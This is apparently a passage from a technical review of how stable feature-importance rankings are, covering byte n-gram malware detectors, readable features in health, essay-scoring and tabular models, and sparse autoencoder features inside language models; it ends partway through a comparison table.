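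A signature alone is not a sign of harmless behaviour. A valid signature that someone has checked is real evidence, since it ties a program to a publisher who can be held responsible. But an n-gram from a signature is present whether the signature is valid, expired or copied from another program. Aghakhani and colleagues also point out that malware such as Stuxnet got past security software with valid signatures.

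They showed how easily an attacker can exploit features of this kind. They took 2,494 malicious files that their forest had detected and added byte sequences and strings that are more common in harmless programs, without changing what the malware did. After an average of 34 insertions per file, the forest classified 2,483 of them as harmless.

The mixes could not expose this artefact, because Mohammed and Zhang varied packing but not signing. About 4% of the sampled malware contains the time-stamping n-gram, which implies roughly 1,400 such files in the full collection. That is enough to build a mix in which half of the harmless files and half of the malicious files are signed. Signatures would then not help a model tell the classes apart, and any drop in accuracy would show how much the earlier models relied on them.

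## What changes when the features are readable

Mohammed and Zhang's experts had to look up several byte sequences to learn that all of them came from digital signatures. If the classifier had used a single feature named "has a digital signature", nobody would have needed to look anything up, and that feature would probably have ranked first in every run. But rankings also changed across the same researchers' EMBER runs, which used named features. Readable features might make a ranking easier to understand or more stable, but evidence for one effect is not evidence for the other.

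### Replacing the n-grams or adding to them

The most direct approach is to train the model only on named properties, such as which functions a program imports or whether it has a signature. Any explanation then describes the model in use, with no translation step that could introduce errors. The usual objection is that named properties are cruder than what they replace, so the model will be less accurate.

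Vatiwutipong, Keeratisiwakul and colleagues (2026) tested this on hospital records in *xMICD*. Hospitals record diagnoses using an international system of codes, and the US version has about 70,000. An existing method called ICD2Vec turns a patient's codes into 1,024 numbers, none of which means anything by itself. The readable alternative is a set of yes-or-no features, such as whether the patient has any diagnosis in a certain group of diseases, but these generally gave worse predictions. Vatiwutipong and colleagues kept the groups but replaced yes-or-no membership with degrees of membership.

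1. **Choose a typical code** for each group, the one most similar to the group's other codes.
2. **Compare each of the patient's codes** with each typical code, using ICD2Vec's numbers.
3. **Rescale the results** for each of the patient's codes, so that the most similar group gets 1 and the least similar gets 0.
4. **Take the highest value** that each group received from any of the patient's codes.

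Here is an invented patient with two diagnoses, one from group A and one from group B:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis, similarity | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| First diagnosis, rescaled | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second diagnosis, similarity | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Second diagnosis, rescaled | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Final features | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

With 209 or 553 groups, these features predicted about as well as ICD2Vec on five tasks, including deaths in intensive care and return visits to an emergency department within 72 hours. With only 31 groups they did much worse. So using readable features need not reduce accuracy much if there are enough of them. But they have become harder to interpret, because the patient in the example scores 0.5 for group C without having any disease in it.

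Briguglio and Saad recommend adding named properties to the n-grams instead. This keeps the n-grams' information, but the model may not use the added properties much. Byte 6-grams made up less than a quarter of the features in Mohammed and Zhang's models but still held most of the top ranks.

The earlier arithmetic for identical columns suggests one reason. Suppose "has a digital signature" has exactly the same column as 59 n-grams. Under a squared penalty all 60 columns get equal weights, so the named property gets a sixtieth of the total and an analyst may never notice it. Developers could prevent this by penalising the named property less. If the penalty on column j is c_j times its squared weight, the cheapest way to reach a total weight of S is

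$$w_j = S \cdot \frac{1/c_j}{\sum_k 1/c_k}$$

With c = 1 for each n-gram and 0.01 for the named property, the property gets 100/159 of the weight, or 63%. With an absolute-value penalty, any discount moves the whole weight to the named property, because each unit of weight is penalized less there. The explanation would still be faithful, since the model would rely on that property, and the top feature would no longer depend on which copy the software happened to pick. But few n-grams will match a named property exactly, and for near copies developers would have to check how much the discount reduces accuracy.

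### Having a language model write the features

Thinking up hundreds of named properties takes people a long time. Poesia and Sampaio (2025), in *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, used a language model instead. Each feature is a short Python function that takes an input, such as an image or a chess position, and returns a number. A sentence in the code describes what the function measures. For telling a handwritten 8 from a 5, for example, one function counts the loose ends of pen strokes, because the closed loops of an 8 have few. Poesia and Sampaio call the resulting models LeaPR, for Learned Programmatic Representations.

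The experiments used two methods to get useful functions, F2 and D-ID3. In F2, the language model writes ten functions at a time. Before each new batch, the software trains a random forest on all the functions so far and shows the language model some of the most important ones and a random selection of the others, with their importance scores. D-ID3 grows a decision tree. At each step, the software finds the branch with the most errors and gives the language model the decisions that lead there, along with labelled examples if the inputs can be written as text. The language model then writes functions to separate those cases. Both methods produce at most 1,000 functions, and a random forest of 500 trees makes the final predictions.

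| Task | Best LeaPR model | Random forest on raw input | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, accuracy | 96.9% | 95.6% | 98.8% (neural network) |
| Pictures of clothing, accuracy | 88.5% | 88.3% | 90.9% (neural network) |
| Human or AI-written text, F1-score | 98.8% | Not tested | 99.0% (Ghostbuster, a specialised detector) |
| Chess, picks the best move | 33.5% | 14.5% | 30.3% (neural network) |

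The written features helped a lot in chess but hardly at all with pictures of clothing. In chess, the LeaPR model trained on 200,000 positions and the neural network on 50 million. The same kind of network reached 58.5% with 500 million positions, while Poesia and Sampaio's forests barely improved with more than 200,000. All four LeaPR results came from D-ID3 with GPT-5 mini, which is now more than a year old. A stronger model might write better features. With an older model's features, LeaPR predicted the winning chances in chess slightly better but picked the best move only 17.2% of the time.

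A reader can understand any one of these functions, but the whole model is harder to follow. One chess model can involve up to 50,000 lines of code, so a person still needs something like SHAP to find the functions that matter. Retraining also creates a new problem, because a language model that starts afresh will write a different set of functions. Someone will then have to decide which functions in the two sets measure the same thing before comparing the rankings. Poesia and Sampaio report no test of how much the top features change between runs.

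### Keeping the model and changing the explanation

The remaining designs leave the original model unchanged. That suits an organisation that wants to keep its existing n-gram detector, but the explanation then has an extra step that can fail.

One option is to translate the attributions into readable terms. SHAP needs the model's output for combinations of features, so a translation normally has to work in both directions. That is often impossible. Software can label a photograph "smiling, no hat", but it cannot recover the photograph from the label. *Latent SHAP* (Bitton, Malach and colleagues, 2022) needs only the translation into readable terms.

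1. **Make altered copies** of the input by mixing its values with those of other inputs, and run the model on each copy.
2. **Translate each copy** into readable terms and store the translation with the model's score.
3. **Estimate the score** for each combination of readable terms that SHAP needs. The estimate is an average of the stored scores, with the most weight on the most similar translations.
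4. **Compute SHAP values** from these estimates.

They first tested the method on eight artificial measurements and an exactly reversible translation, so they could compute the correct attributions directly. With 200 background samples, the average cosine similarity between the estimated and correct attributions was 0.93, where 1 means the two are in the same proportions. When the translation contained small errors, the average was between 0.78 and 0.90. Translating the SHAP values themselves gave very poor results. This test checks only the arithmetic, because its "readable" terms were principal components, which are weighted mixtures of all eight measurements and no easier to read than the originals.

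The second test used a network that predicts whether people will find a celebrity's photograph attractive. A separate network translated each photograph into 39 attributes, such as "smiling" and "heavy makeup". There was no correct answer to check against, so Bitton and colleagues compared the overall results with the correlations in the data and found that they matched well. This match is weak evidence about the network, because the method gives credit according to resemblance and can therefore credit an attribute that merely accompanies what the network uses. The ranking was also not entirely stable. In one photograph, "high cheekbones" was the seventh most important attribute with 50 background samples but fell out of the top nine with 150.

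Malware analysts would have another problem at step 2. Mixing two rows of n-grams usually gives a row that no real file would produce, so they would have nothing to translate. They would have to alter the files instead of the rows, as in the removal tests.

The other option is a surrogate model built on readable features. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, used this to study six neural networks that grade school essays. The essays answered three different prompts, with about 12,700 essays for each, and separate networks scored them for "Expression" and "Conventions" (grammar, punctuation and usage). Hemenway and Wolfe described each essay by 61 features, such as average sentence length, and tried to reproduce the networks' scores from those alone. They measured success by

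$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared gap between surrogate and network}}{\text{variance of the network's scores}}$$

A surrogate that gives every essay the network's average score gets 0, and a perfect imitation gets 1.

| How the surrogate used the 61 features | R², range over six networks |
|---|---|
| Averaged into six groups chosen from theory | 0.33–0.57 |
| Averaged into clusters of correlated features | 0.26–0.55 |
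| Combined into statistical factors | 0.43–0.86 |
| Kept separate, in a random forest | 0.81–0.95 |

The random forest did best even though it had the hardest test, on essays it had not trained on. Hemenway and Wolfe computed SHAP values for it only after seeing this result. This order is sensible because the six theoretical groups would have given the tidiest explanation, but of a model that imitates the networks badly.

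Even an R² of 0.95 does not prove that the network uses the features in the surrogate. Jacobs and colleagues' decision tree matched a network's decisions perfectly using three bytes that the network did not need. If the best surrogate built from named properties reached an R² of only 0.5 for an n-gram detector, it would miss half the variation in the detector's scores, and an analyst could start decoding there.

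### Scoring how readable a feature is

All these designs depend on someone's judgement that a feature is readable. Vatiwutipong and colleagues judged their own features, using criteria from Zytek and colleagues. The Feature Understandability Scale instead collects ratings from the intended readers. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a questionnaire with eight or nine items per feature, depending on whether the feature is a number or a category. People answer each item on a five-point scale, and the average is the feature's score. Some items cover what the feature is and how it is measured, and others cover its relation to the outcome, so the score combines properties that Zytek and colleagues treat separately.

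In a pilot with 54 usable responses, people rated features from two public datasets, one about phone customers who might leave and one about medical signs of smoking. They found contract type and age easiest to understand, and "Partner" and "hearing (left)" hardest, even though the last two look like plain English. Rossberg and colleagues suggest that people did not know how hearing was measured. A feature's name can therefore be readable even when its values are not.

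A later, larger study, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026), collected about 30 ratings per feature. For each dataset, the researchers trained one random forest on the five most informative features and a second on the five that people understood best among the eight or nine most informative. In the smoking data, the second selection replaced a liver enzyme and a measure of kidney function with age and weight.

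| | Phone customers | Smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, most informative five | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| Balanced accuracy, better-understood five | 75.3% | 75.5% |
| Mean understandability, most informative five | 3.96 | 3.54 |
| Mean understandability, better-understood five | 4.16 | 3.79 |
| Choices in favour of the better-understood version | 185 of 300 | 200 of 300 |

Switching to readable features barely reduced accuracy. Using only five features reduced it more, since a forest with all 24 measurements averaged 83.1% on the smoking data. A readable explanation may therefore require a noticeably less accurate model if it must also be short.

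The last row comes from 60 people who saw pairs of explanations for the same prediction and picked the one they understood better. After allowing for differences between people, Rossberg and colleagues estimate that people pick the explanation with the better-understood features about 65% of the time in the phone data and 72% in the smoking data. When another 59 people rated explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50, the differences were only 1.03 and 0.08 points, and neither was statistically significant. These results do not conflict, because side-by-side comparison is more sensitive to small differences. Both methods measure how well people feel they understand an explanation, not whether they could predict what the model would do.

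The scale was not designed to find features that give stable rankings, and it can select features that give unstable ones. For phone customers, the five better-understood features include both monthly charges and total charges. Each is easy to understand, but a customer's total depends heavily on the monthly amount, so a model could partly substitute one for the other.

### What byte n-grams still do better

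Software needs a parser, a component that reads the file format, to find out which functions a program imports. Parsers take time and can fail on damaged files or on unusual ones, which malware authors have good reason to produce. Byte n-grams need no parser. Raff and colleagues give this as a main reason for keeping their government detector, because it returns an answer for every file. The code that applies the model takes only a few lines in most programming languages, so it also runs on old systems.

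In their experience, nothing else meets the detector's tight limits on size and delay while processing several gigabytes of data per second. These limits rule out many readable designs, however accurate they are. A forest that runs hundreds of Python functions on each file would have little chance of meeting them.

The detector has also improved without becoming more readable. Raff and colleagues doubled the training set to 5.1 million files, collected the 10 million most frequent 6-grams, and used a penalised linear model to reduce them to about 33,000. They tested the new model on malware that every antivirus product on the scanning service VirusTotal had at first classified as harmless. It caught 49% of the 32-bit Windows programs in this set, up from 32% with the old model, and 36% of the 64-bit ones, up from less than 1%. Some of the gain may come from using 6-grams instead of 8-grams,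 but the larger training set probably explains most of it. Choosing the n-grams for a model of this size now takes four hours, compared with about a month using the previous software.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the n-gram detector as a first filter and run a slower model that uses named properties on the files the detector selects. The slower model's explanation can help an analyst understand what a file does, but it does not explain why the detector selected the file, and it does not help with malware that the detector missed.

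### Do readable features keep their rank?

Readable features changed rank after retraining in the freight study, the breast-cancer data and the EMBER runs. Readability therefore does not guarantee a stable ranking, but these cases do not establish whether it makes rankings more stable.

The ranking of a readable feature can also depend on how its values are written, as in the example from Hwang and colleagues in which age fell from first to fifth with the model unchanged. They had replaced each exact age with the median of one of twelve equal ranges, and the SHAP value of age dropped from 0.99 to 0.37. Ages in the data run from 17 to 94, so each range covers about six and a half years. The change is not entirely trivial, because the model received a slightly different age, and a difference of a year or two can cross a threshold in a model made of decision trees. But a reader would see the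 word "age" in both explanations and could not tell that the input had changed.

They also trained a new model for each way of dividing up age. For some people, age then moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking. With only eight features in the dataset, a shift that large is possible only because the software splits each categorical feature, such as occupation, into many yes-or-no columns and ranks them separately. Some of the movement is also legitimate, because a model given age in five broad ranges has less information about it than one given the exact number, and may actually rely on it less.

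Splitting categories into columns creates the same redundancy as overlapping n-grams. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a medical model with one column for "smoker = yes" and another for "smoker = no". Either column determines the other. An explanation may give high importance to both or to only one, and anyone can read both names. For race, they added up the columns, a grouping method that also works for n-grams.

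An older experiment seems more encouraging. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) trained text classifiers twice with different random starting weights. They compared the top 25% of features in each explanation, once with single words (or pieces of words) as features and once with whole sentences. The table gives the median difference in Jaccard overlap, in percentage points. A positive number means that the explanations agreed more when the features were sentences.

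| | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT | DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | +20 | +5 | +14 | +22 |
| Medical abstracts | +15 | +11 | +9 | +17 |
| Wikipedia articles | −25 | −19 | −25 | −4 |

Sentences were more stable in eight of the twelve cases, but with every model they were less stable on Wikipedia articles. With BERT on film reviews, the two trained models picked exactly the same sentences in 53% of reviews. Chance cannot explain that, because in a review of eight sentences, two random choices of two sentences would match only once in 28 tries.

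Chance may also explain another result from Zafar and colleagues. When they compared a trained model with an untrained one, the two models' top sentences had no overlap in 49% of reviews, while their top words had no overlap in only 8%. They count this in favour of sentences, since an untrained model should give a different explanation. But two pairs of sentences drawn at random from the same eight have no overlap 54% of the time. Because short lists often don't overlap, the comparison may be weak evidence about which kind of explanation is better.

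They also explained the same prediction ten times with the same model. Sentence rankings agreed better than word rankings in every case, by 12 to 67 percentage points, probably because a text has far fewer sentences than words. Their software tested slightly more than 2,048 combinations of features. Eleven sentences have 2,048 combinations, so for short texts the software could test them all and didn't have to rely on a random sample. When they scored each word and added up the scores within each sentence, the sentence rankings often varied more than the word rankings. So the improvement came from giving SHAP fewer features, and a malware analyst might get the same benefit by grouping unreadable n-grams.

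Words are as readable as sentences, so this experiment tests the effect of unit size. A direct test of readability would compare readable with unreadable features on the same task and measure how much each ranking changes after retraining. None of these studies does that. Vatiwutipong and colleagues come closest by comparing named disease groups with ICD2Vec's unreadable features on the same patients, but they measure accuracy and readability, not stability. Hemenway and Wolfe leave the stability of their rankings to future work.

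For malware, a fair version of the test would need three sets of features from the same files: single n-grams, n-grams grouped by overlap, and named properties. Each set should have about the same number of features or groups, because shorter lists overlap more by chance. If named properties were more stable than single n-grams but no more stable than the groups, the benefit would come from removing redundancy. This result seems likely, since a name has no effect on training.

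### What people can do with a name

When features are readable, a reader can notice that two of them are nearly the same. Poesia and Sampaio used SHAP to find out how their LeaPR model recognises AI-written text, and two of the three most important features concerned kinds of quotation marks. Anyone who reads the descriptions can group those two in a few seconds, whereas Mohammed and Zhang needed security experts to establish that two n-grams were nearly the same.

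The quotation marks also look like an artefact. Texts by people usually had only curly or only straight marks, perhaps because of the writer's device settings, while AI-written texts often mixed the two. The other top feature was the share of the text inside parentheses, and people wrote nearly all the texts where it exceeded 10%. These habits may well separate the two groups in this collection, but a student could change every quotation mark in an essay with one command. Readers could not detect this problem from the model's F1-score of 98.8%.

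Their second example uses photographs of land birds and water birds. The LeaPR model correctly classified every land bird on a land background, but only 84% of those on a water background. Poesia and Sampaio looked at the first land bird it mistook for a water bird. Two of the three most important features mentioned "vegetation" in their descriptions, so the model was judging the bird partly by its surroundings. One photograph is not much evidence, but it fits the drop in accuracy and suggests what to fix.

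Names also let people compare a model with what they know about the subject. Hemenway and Wolfe compared the top fifteen features of each surrogate with the official grading criteria. Features that match the criteria had 90% to 95% of the importance for Expression, but only 12% to 18% for Conventions, where measures of cohesion and completeness ranked above grammar and punctuation. The network may be giving higher Conventions scores to essays that are good overall, or the 61 features may measure grammar too crudely to show its effect. One researcher decided which features match which criteria, and those decisions could also be wrong. The explanation doesn't show which of these is the reason, but it lets readers see the mismatch, which they could not have done with a list of byte codes.

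When features are readable, people can sometimes spot an error using ordinary knowledge. In one example explanation from Rossberg and colleagues' pilot, a customer is predicted to stay because of a "tenure of 6487.79". Tenure in this dataset is in months, so the customer would have joined the phone company more than 540 years ago. The number is presumably the customer's total charges, mislabeled as tenure. With unreadable features, a mistake like this could easily go unnoticed.

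None of this means that a readable explanation will improve people's decisions. Zafar and colleagues asked people to judge film reviews and Wikipedia articles, with the most important 10% of the text highlighted for some of them:

| Highlighting | Film reviews, correct | Wikipedia articles, correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 62% |
| Words | 80% | 61% |
| Sentences | 84% | 65% |

On film reviews, people did best with no highlighting. On the Wikipedia articles, where they had to recognise promotional writing, highlighting sentences seemed to help a little, but the differences were too small to rule out chance.

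### When the name is wrong

A feature's name can misdescribe what the software calculates. One of the 61 essay features is called "avg_word_frequency", which sounds like a measure of how common the words are. The software computes it from average word length. Hemenway and Wolfe point this out, but a teacher who saw only the ranking would be misled.

"Cohesion strength", the top feature in all six of their surrogates, has a subtler problem. It combines the overlap in vocabulary between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences. "Response completeness", which also ranked high every time, depends only on the number of sentences, up to a maximum of five. A reader would probably conclude that the networks give higher scores to cohesive essays, when they may mostly give higher scores to longer ones. Ranking vocabulary overlap and sentence count separately would help distinguish the two.

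The hospital features can mislead in a more serious way. In one version, Vatiwutipong and colleagues used single codes as reference points, and the code for a "Do Not Resuscitate" order was among the most influential features for predicting deaths. A high value means that the patient's diagnoses resemble that code in ICD2Vec's numbers, whether or not the patient has such an order. The researchers warn about this kind of misreading, but to prevent it, the warning would have to appear beside the feature every time a doctor sees it.

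Even an accurate reading of a feature may not be useful. A malware analyst will recognise the n-gram 909090909090 as six instructions that do nothing, but Raff and colleagues find long runs of it in both harmless and malicious programs, so knowing what it means does not explain why a model would give it weight.

People can also exploit a familiar feature name. Hwang and colleagues imagine a company that wants to hide from an auditor how much its model relies on age. They used software to search for the age ranges that would push age furthest down the SHAP ranking, without retraining the model. For at least 88% of people, the new explanation still added up to the model's original decision. In data on public health insurance, merging the White and Black categories was enough to bring the importance of race close to zero. Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits cover how developers prepared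 the data as well as the model. Auditors would then need to ask for the exact definition of every feature near the top of the ranking, and of any feature they expected to find there but didn't.

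## Applying the same checks to features learned inside a language model

Some features have no exact definition that an auditor could request. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called an activation, which every layer updates. Each number may respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations in terms of features that people might understand.

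### How a sparse autoencoder works

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) uses a public sparse autoencoder for Pythia-70M, a small language model. The autoencoder has 32,768 features, at most 16 of which are active for any one token.

1. **Score the features.** Every feature has an *encoder direction*. Its score is high if the activation points that way.
2. **Keep the top few.** A TopK autoencoder keeps the k highest positive scores, here 16, and sets the rest to 0. The features that keep their scores are active.
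3. **Rebuild the activation.** Every feature also has a *decoder direction*. Multiply each active feature's decoder direction by its score and add up the results.
4. **Adjust all the directions** to bring the rebuilt activation closer to the original, and repeat over a large collection of text.

With z for the scores after step 2, d for the decoder directions and b for a constant, the rebuilt activation is

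$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

An older type, the ReLU autoencoder, keeps every positive score and relies on a penalty during training to limit the number of active features.

Nobody decides in advance what a feature stands for, so at first it has only a number. A language model usually names it. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads 15 passages, including the ten that activate the feature most strongly, and writes a short description. The model then uses the description to predict which of 14 other passages activate the feature. The detection score is the share it gets right.

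Such a name is a hypothesis, and some are wrong. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of learned features, described one feature as responding to web development instructions. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports that texts written to fit that description did not activate the feature, which instead responds to material about the programming language Dart. Another feature, supposedly for third-person singular verbs, responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. To catch such errors, *SAGE* (2025) has a language model propose several descriptions, test them on the autoencoder and revise them. Even a correct description covers only what activates the feature, not how the feature affects the language model's output.

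### How many features come back

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. Each autoencoder learns its features in a different order, so they first paired the features using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones). They paired the encoder and decoder directions separately, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. That threshold allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, which is much closer than chance because two random directions in hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

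Two autoencoders trained for Pythia-160M with different seeds, each with 32,768 features, shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared 30%. Adding more seeds raised the share of matched features only slowly. Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders for Pythia-160M and found that about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no match in the other eight.

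People could understand many of the unmatched features. One was named "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", and the name had a detection score of 0.865, yet the feature's nearest available partner in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words. A single training run evidently misses some understandable features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder divides up activations in a useful way but doesn't list every feature the model uses.

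Smaller autoencoders learn much more similar features each time they are trained. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained a 15-feature autoencoder five times, and 93.3% of the features matched on average. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of matching features fell from 91.8% with 512 features to 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768, though the largest autoencoder also had twice as many active features. Paulo and Belrose found that allowing more active features lowers the overlap and training for longer raises it.

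Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*, reporting a consistency of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M. This is the average cosine similarity over all matched pairs, so it can be high even if a fair number of features have no good match. They also chose the settings that gave the highest consistency. Their result shows that careful tuning can make most features recur, but it doesn't contradict the lower counts from Paulo and Belrose.

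The studies disagree about which type of autoencoder is most stable. Song and colleagues found TopK more stable than ReLU, whereas Paulo and Belrose found the reverse on GPT-2, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues. One possible reason is that Song and colleagues' ReLU autoencoders had many rarely active features, which lowered their average stability.

### Which features are stable

Gerasimov and colleagues measured stability feature by feature. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. If X of them did, the estimated probability of reappearing is

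$$\hat{p} = \frac{X}{95}$$

They call a feature stable if this is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. By that standard 52% were stable and 10% unstable, with the rest in between. Here is how other types compared on the same layer of GPT-2:

| Type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
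| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

ReLU is very stable but rebuilds the activations less accurately. The autoencoders in the last two rows are equally accurate, yet JumpReLU has a third as many unstable features, so accuracy alone does not explain the instability. Even with longer training, about 8% of the TopK autoencoders' features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

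The unstable features matter less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues compared switching off some stable features with switching off four times as many unstable ones. They used more unstable features because those are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features). Switching off the stable features still did much more damage to the reconstructed activations and to GPT-2's next-token predictions from those activations.

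Stable and unstable features also tend to have different names. Among features with a detection score above 0.7, the word "substring" appears in the names of 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones. A typical unstable feature responds to the substring "Tro" at the start of words, while a typical stable one responds to "so as to" and similar phrases. Given only the names, GPT-5 could distinguish the two kinds with 88% accuracy.

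Training 96 autoencoders takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict stability from a single run. Using six simple statistics, their classifier ranked a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time. Ranking features by how often they are active was right only 61% of the time. The best single statistic was how close a feature's direction is to its ten nearest neighbours in the same autoencoder. More crowded features were more stable, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues expected and of what one might guess from n-grams, where credit can shift between near-copies.

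The matched features were also active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while second-best matches had a correlation near zero. This suggests that the matches were not just a result of crowding, which could produce false matches because a feature in a crowded region will have a close neighbor in any autoencoder.

### What recurs when a feature does not

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that autoencoders cover the same region of activation space with different directions each time. The region is a subspace, which is everything one can reach by combining a given set of directions. Similarly, a surveyor can give any point on a map as distances east and north, or as distances along two roads that run in other directions.

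They built an artificial example with 100 true features in 32 dimensions to test whether this could cause instability. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. When they trained autoencoders on these data with different seeds, the 80 features reappeared almost every time, but those in the plane did so only about a quarter of the time.

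In GPT-2, the evidence for shared subspaces is weaker than the term might suggest. The unstable features spread over the equivalent of 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Subspaces that large overlap heavily even when chosen at random. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions captures, on average, 60% of a random vector's squared length. Stronger evidence comes from a classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one autoencoder, which worked almost as well on another. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

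### Do the names repeat?

Song and colleagues matched the features of two autoencoders, had software name each feature separately, and asked a language model to rate how similar the two names were from 1 to 10. They averaged 20 pairs at each level of cosine similarity:

| Cosine between the features | Matched pairs | Similarity of names |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07–0.11 | 34 | 1.71 |
| 0.11–0.19 | 311 | 2.19 |
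| 0.19–0.34 | 975 | 3.27 |
| 0.34–0.58 | 1,423 | 4.12 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 13,640 | 8.28 |

So names mostly repeat when the features do. Some of the remaining difference may come from the naming. It would help to have the software name the same feature twice and compare the two names.

A good name is weak evidence that a feature will recur. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, a control like the ones for n-gram rankings. Some features still got high detection scores, because even an untrained model responds to patterns in the text, but the share of stable features fell sharply.

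### Computing attributions

A learned feature's attribution depends on how active it is and how strongly the output responds to its direction. For an output F, such as the log-probability of the correct answer, a common formula is

$$\text{attribution}_i = z_i \,(d_i \cdot \nabla F)$$

where ∇F is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. If a feature has a score of 3, and moving the activation one unit along its direction would raise F by 0.02, its attribution is 0.06. Removing the feature should therefore lower F by about 0.06. For a feature active on several tokens, the contributions are added together.

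The same calculation works between features if we replace F with the score of a feature in a later layer. Repeating it for many pairs gives an attribution graph, a map of which features influence which. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how researchers first replace parts of the model with learned features, add whatever the features fail to reproduce, and hold the attention pattern and normalisation fixed. The result behaves exactly like the original model, but only on the one input it was built for. Researchers can then drop the weakest links to make the graph readable.

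### Testing attributions by intervention

Features inside a language model are easy to remove or strengthen, so researchers can check attributions directly. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) ran such checks on four models. When they removed single features, gradient attributions correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of the cases where it changed.

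Predictions based on how the feature and the output vary together were right in only 17% to 35% of cases, partly because of the scoring. These predictions used only the last token, so they implied no change for a feature that was active only earlier, which was counted as an error. When Guo and colleagues strengthened features to five times their highest observed score, most effects differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half.

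*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) reports much worse results. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a small classifier to recognise positive and negative film reviews from GPT-2's learned features, and explained it with SHAP and two gradient methods. The three methods' feature rankings had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another. Xie and Al-Moubayed then strengthened each feature in GPT-2 and measured whether this favoured "wonderful" or "awful" as the next word. SHAP scores had a correlation of only about 0.28 with the size of the effect and did not reliably predict its direction.

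These results are compatible because Guo and colleagues took gradients through the language model, whereas Xie and Al-Moubayed explained a separate classifier. SHAP may have correctly identified what that classifier uses, but GPT-2 may not use the same features.

The standard attribution graph also doesn't account for the fact that removing one feature can change which features make the top k in the next layer. Li found that the selection changed 84% of the time in one pair of Pythia-70M autoencoders. When Li updated the scores and selected the top 16 again, the median error in the predicted scores fell from 0.74 to 0.12 (predicting no change would give an error of 1).

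Yet predicting the features more accurately made the predictions of the model's output less accurate. Li put the predicted feature values back into Pythia-70M and tested its preference for verbs that agree with their subjects. The average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. The features' changes were too large by themselves because changes in the part of the activation that the autoencoder cannot rebuild normally offset them. Removing a particular feature and running the model again avoids these approximations.

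### Do attributions carry over to another seed?

Li also tested whether an attribution graph from one autoencoder could be rewritten using another's features. Pairing each feature with at most one partner gave a reconstruction score of 0.22, where 1 is perfect. Allowing combinations of several features raised the score to 0.57. Much of the graph therefore recurs in the other autoencoder, even though its individual features do not.

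The result also depends on which features are active. For the part of the graph involving the first autoencoder's active features, combinations reached 0.85, but this fell to 0.47 when Li allowed only features that were also active in the second autoencoder. Adding back the 10% of inactive features that came closest to being selected recovered 73% of the drop. Two graphs can therefore look quite different because some features narrowly missed the top k.

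The most direct test so far uses image models. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a feature, separately removed its match from another autoencoder, and compared how each removal changed the model's output. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the first change. In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches.

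Combining features helped very little here. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, replacing the single match with a weighted combination of the other autoencoder's features raised passes from 304 to 345 out of 2,560. A group of features can cover the same directions as a lost feature without being active on the same inputs. We don't know whether language models would give similar results.

### How this differs from n-grams

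| | Byte n-grams | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
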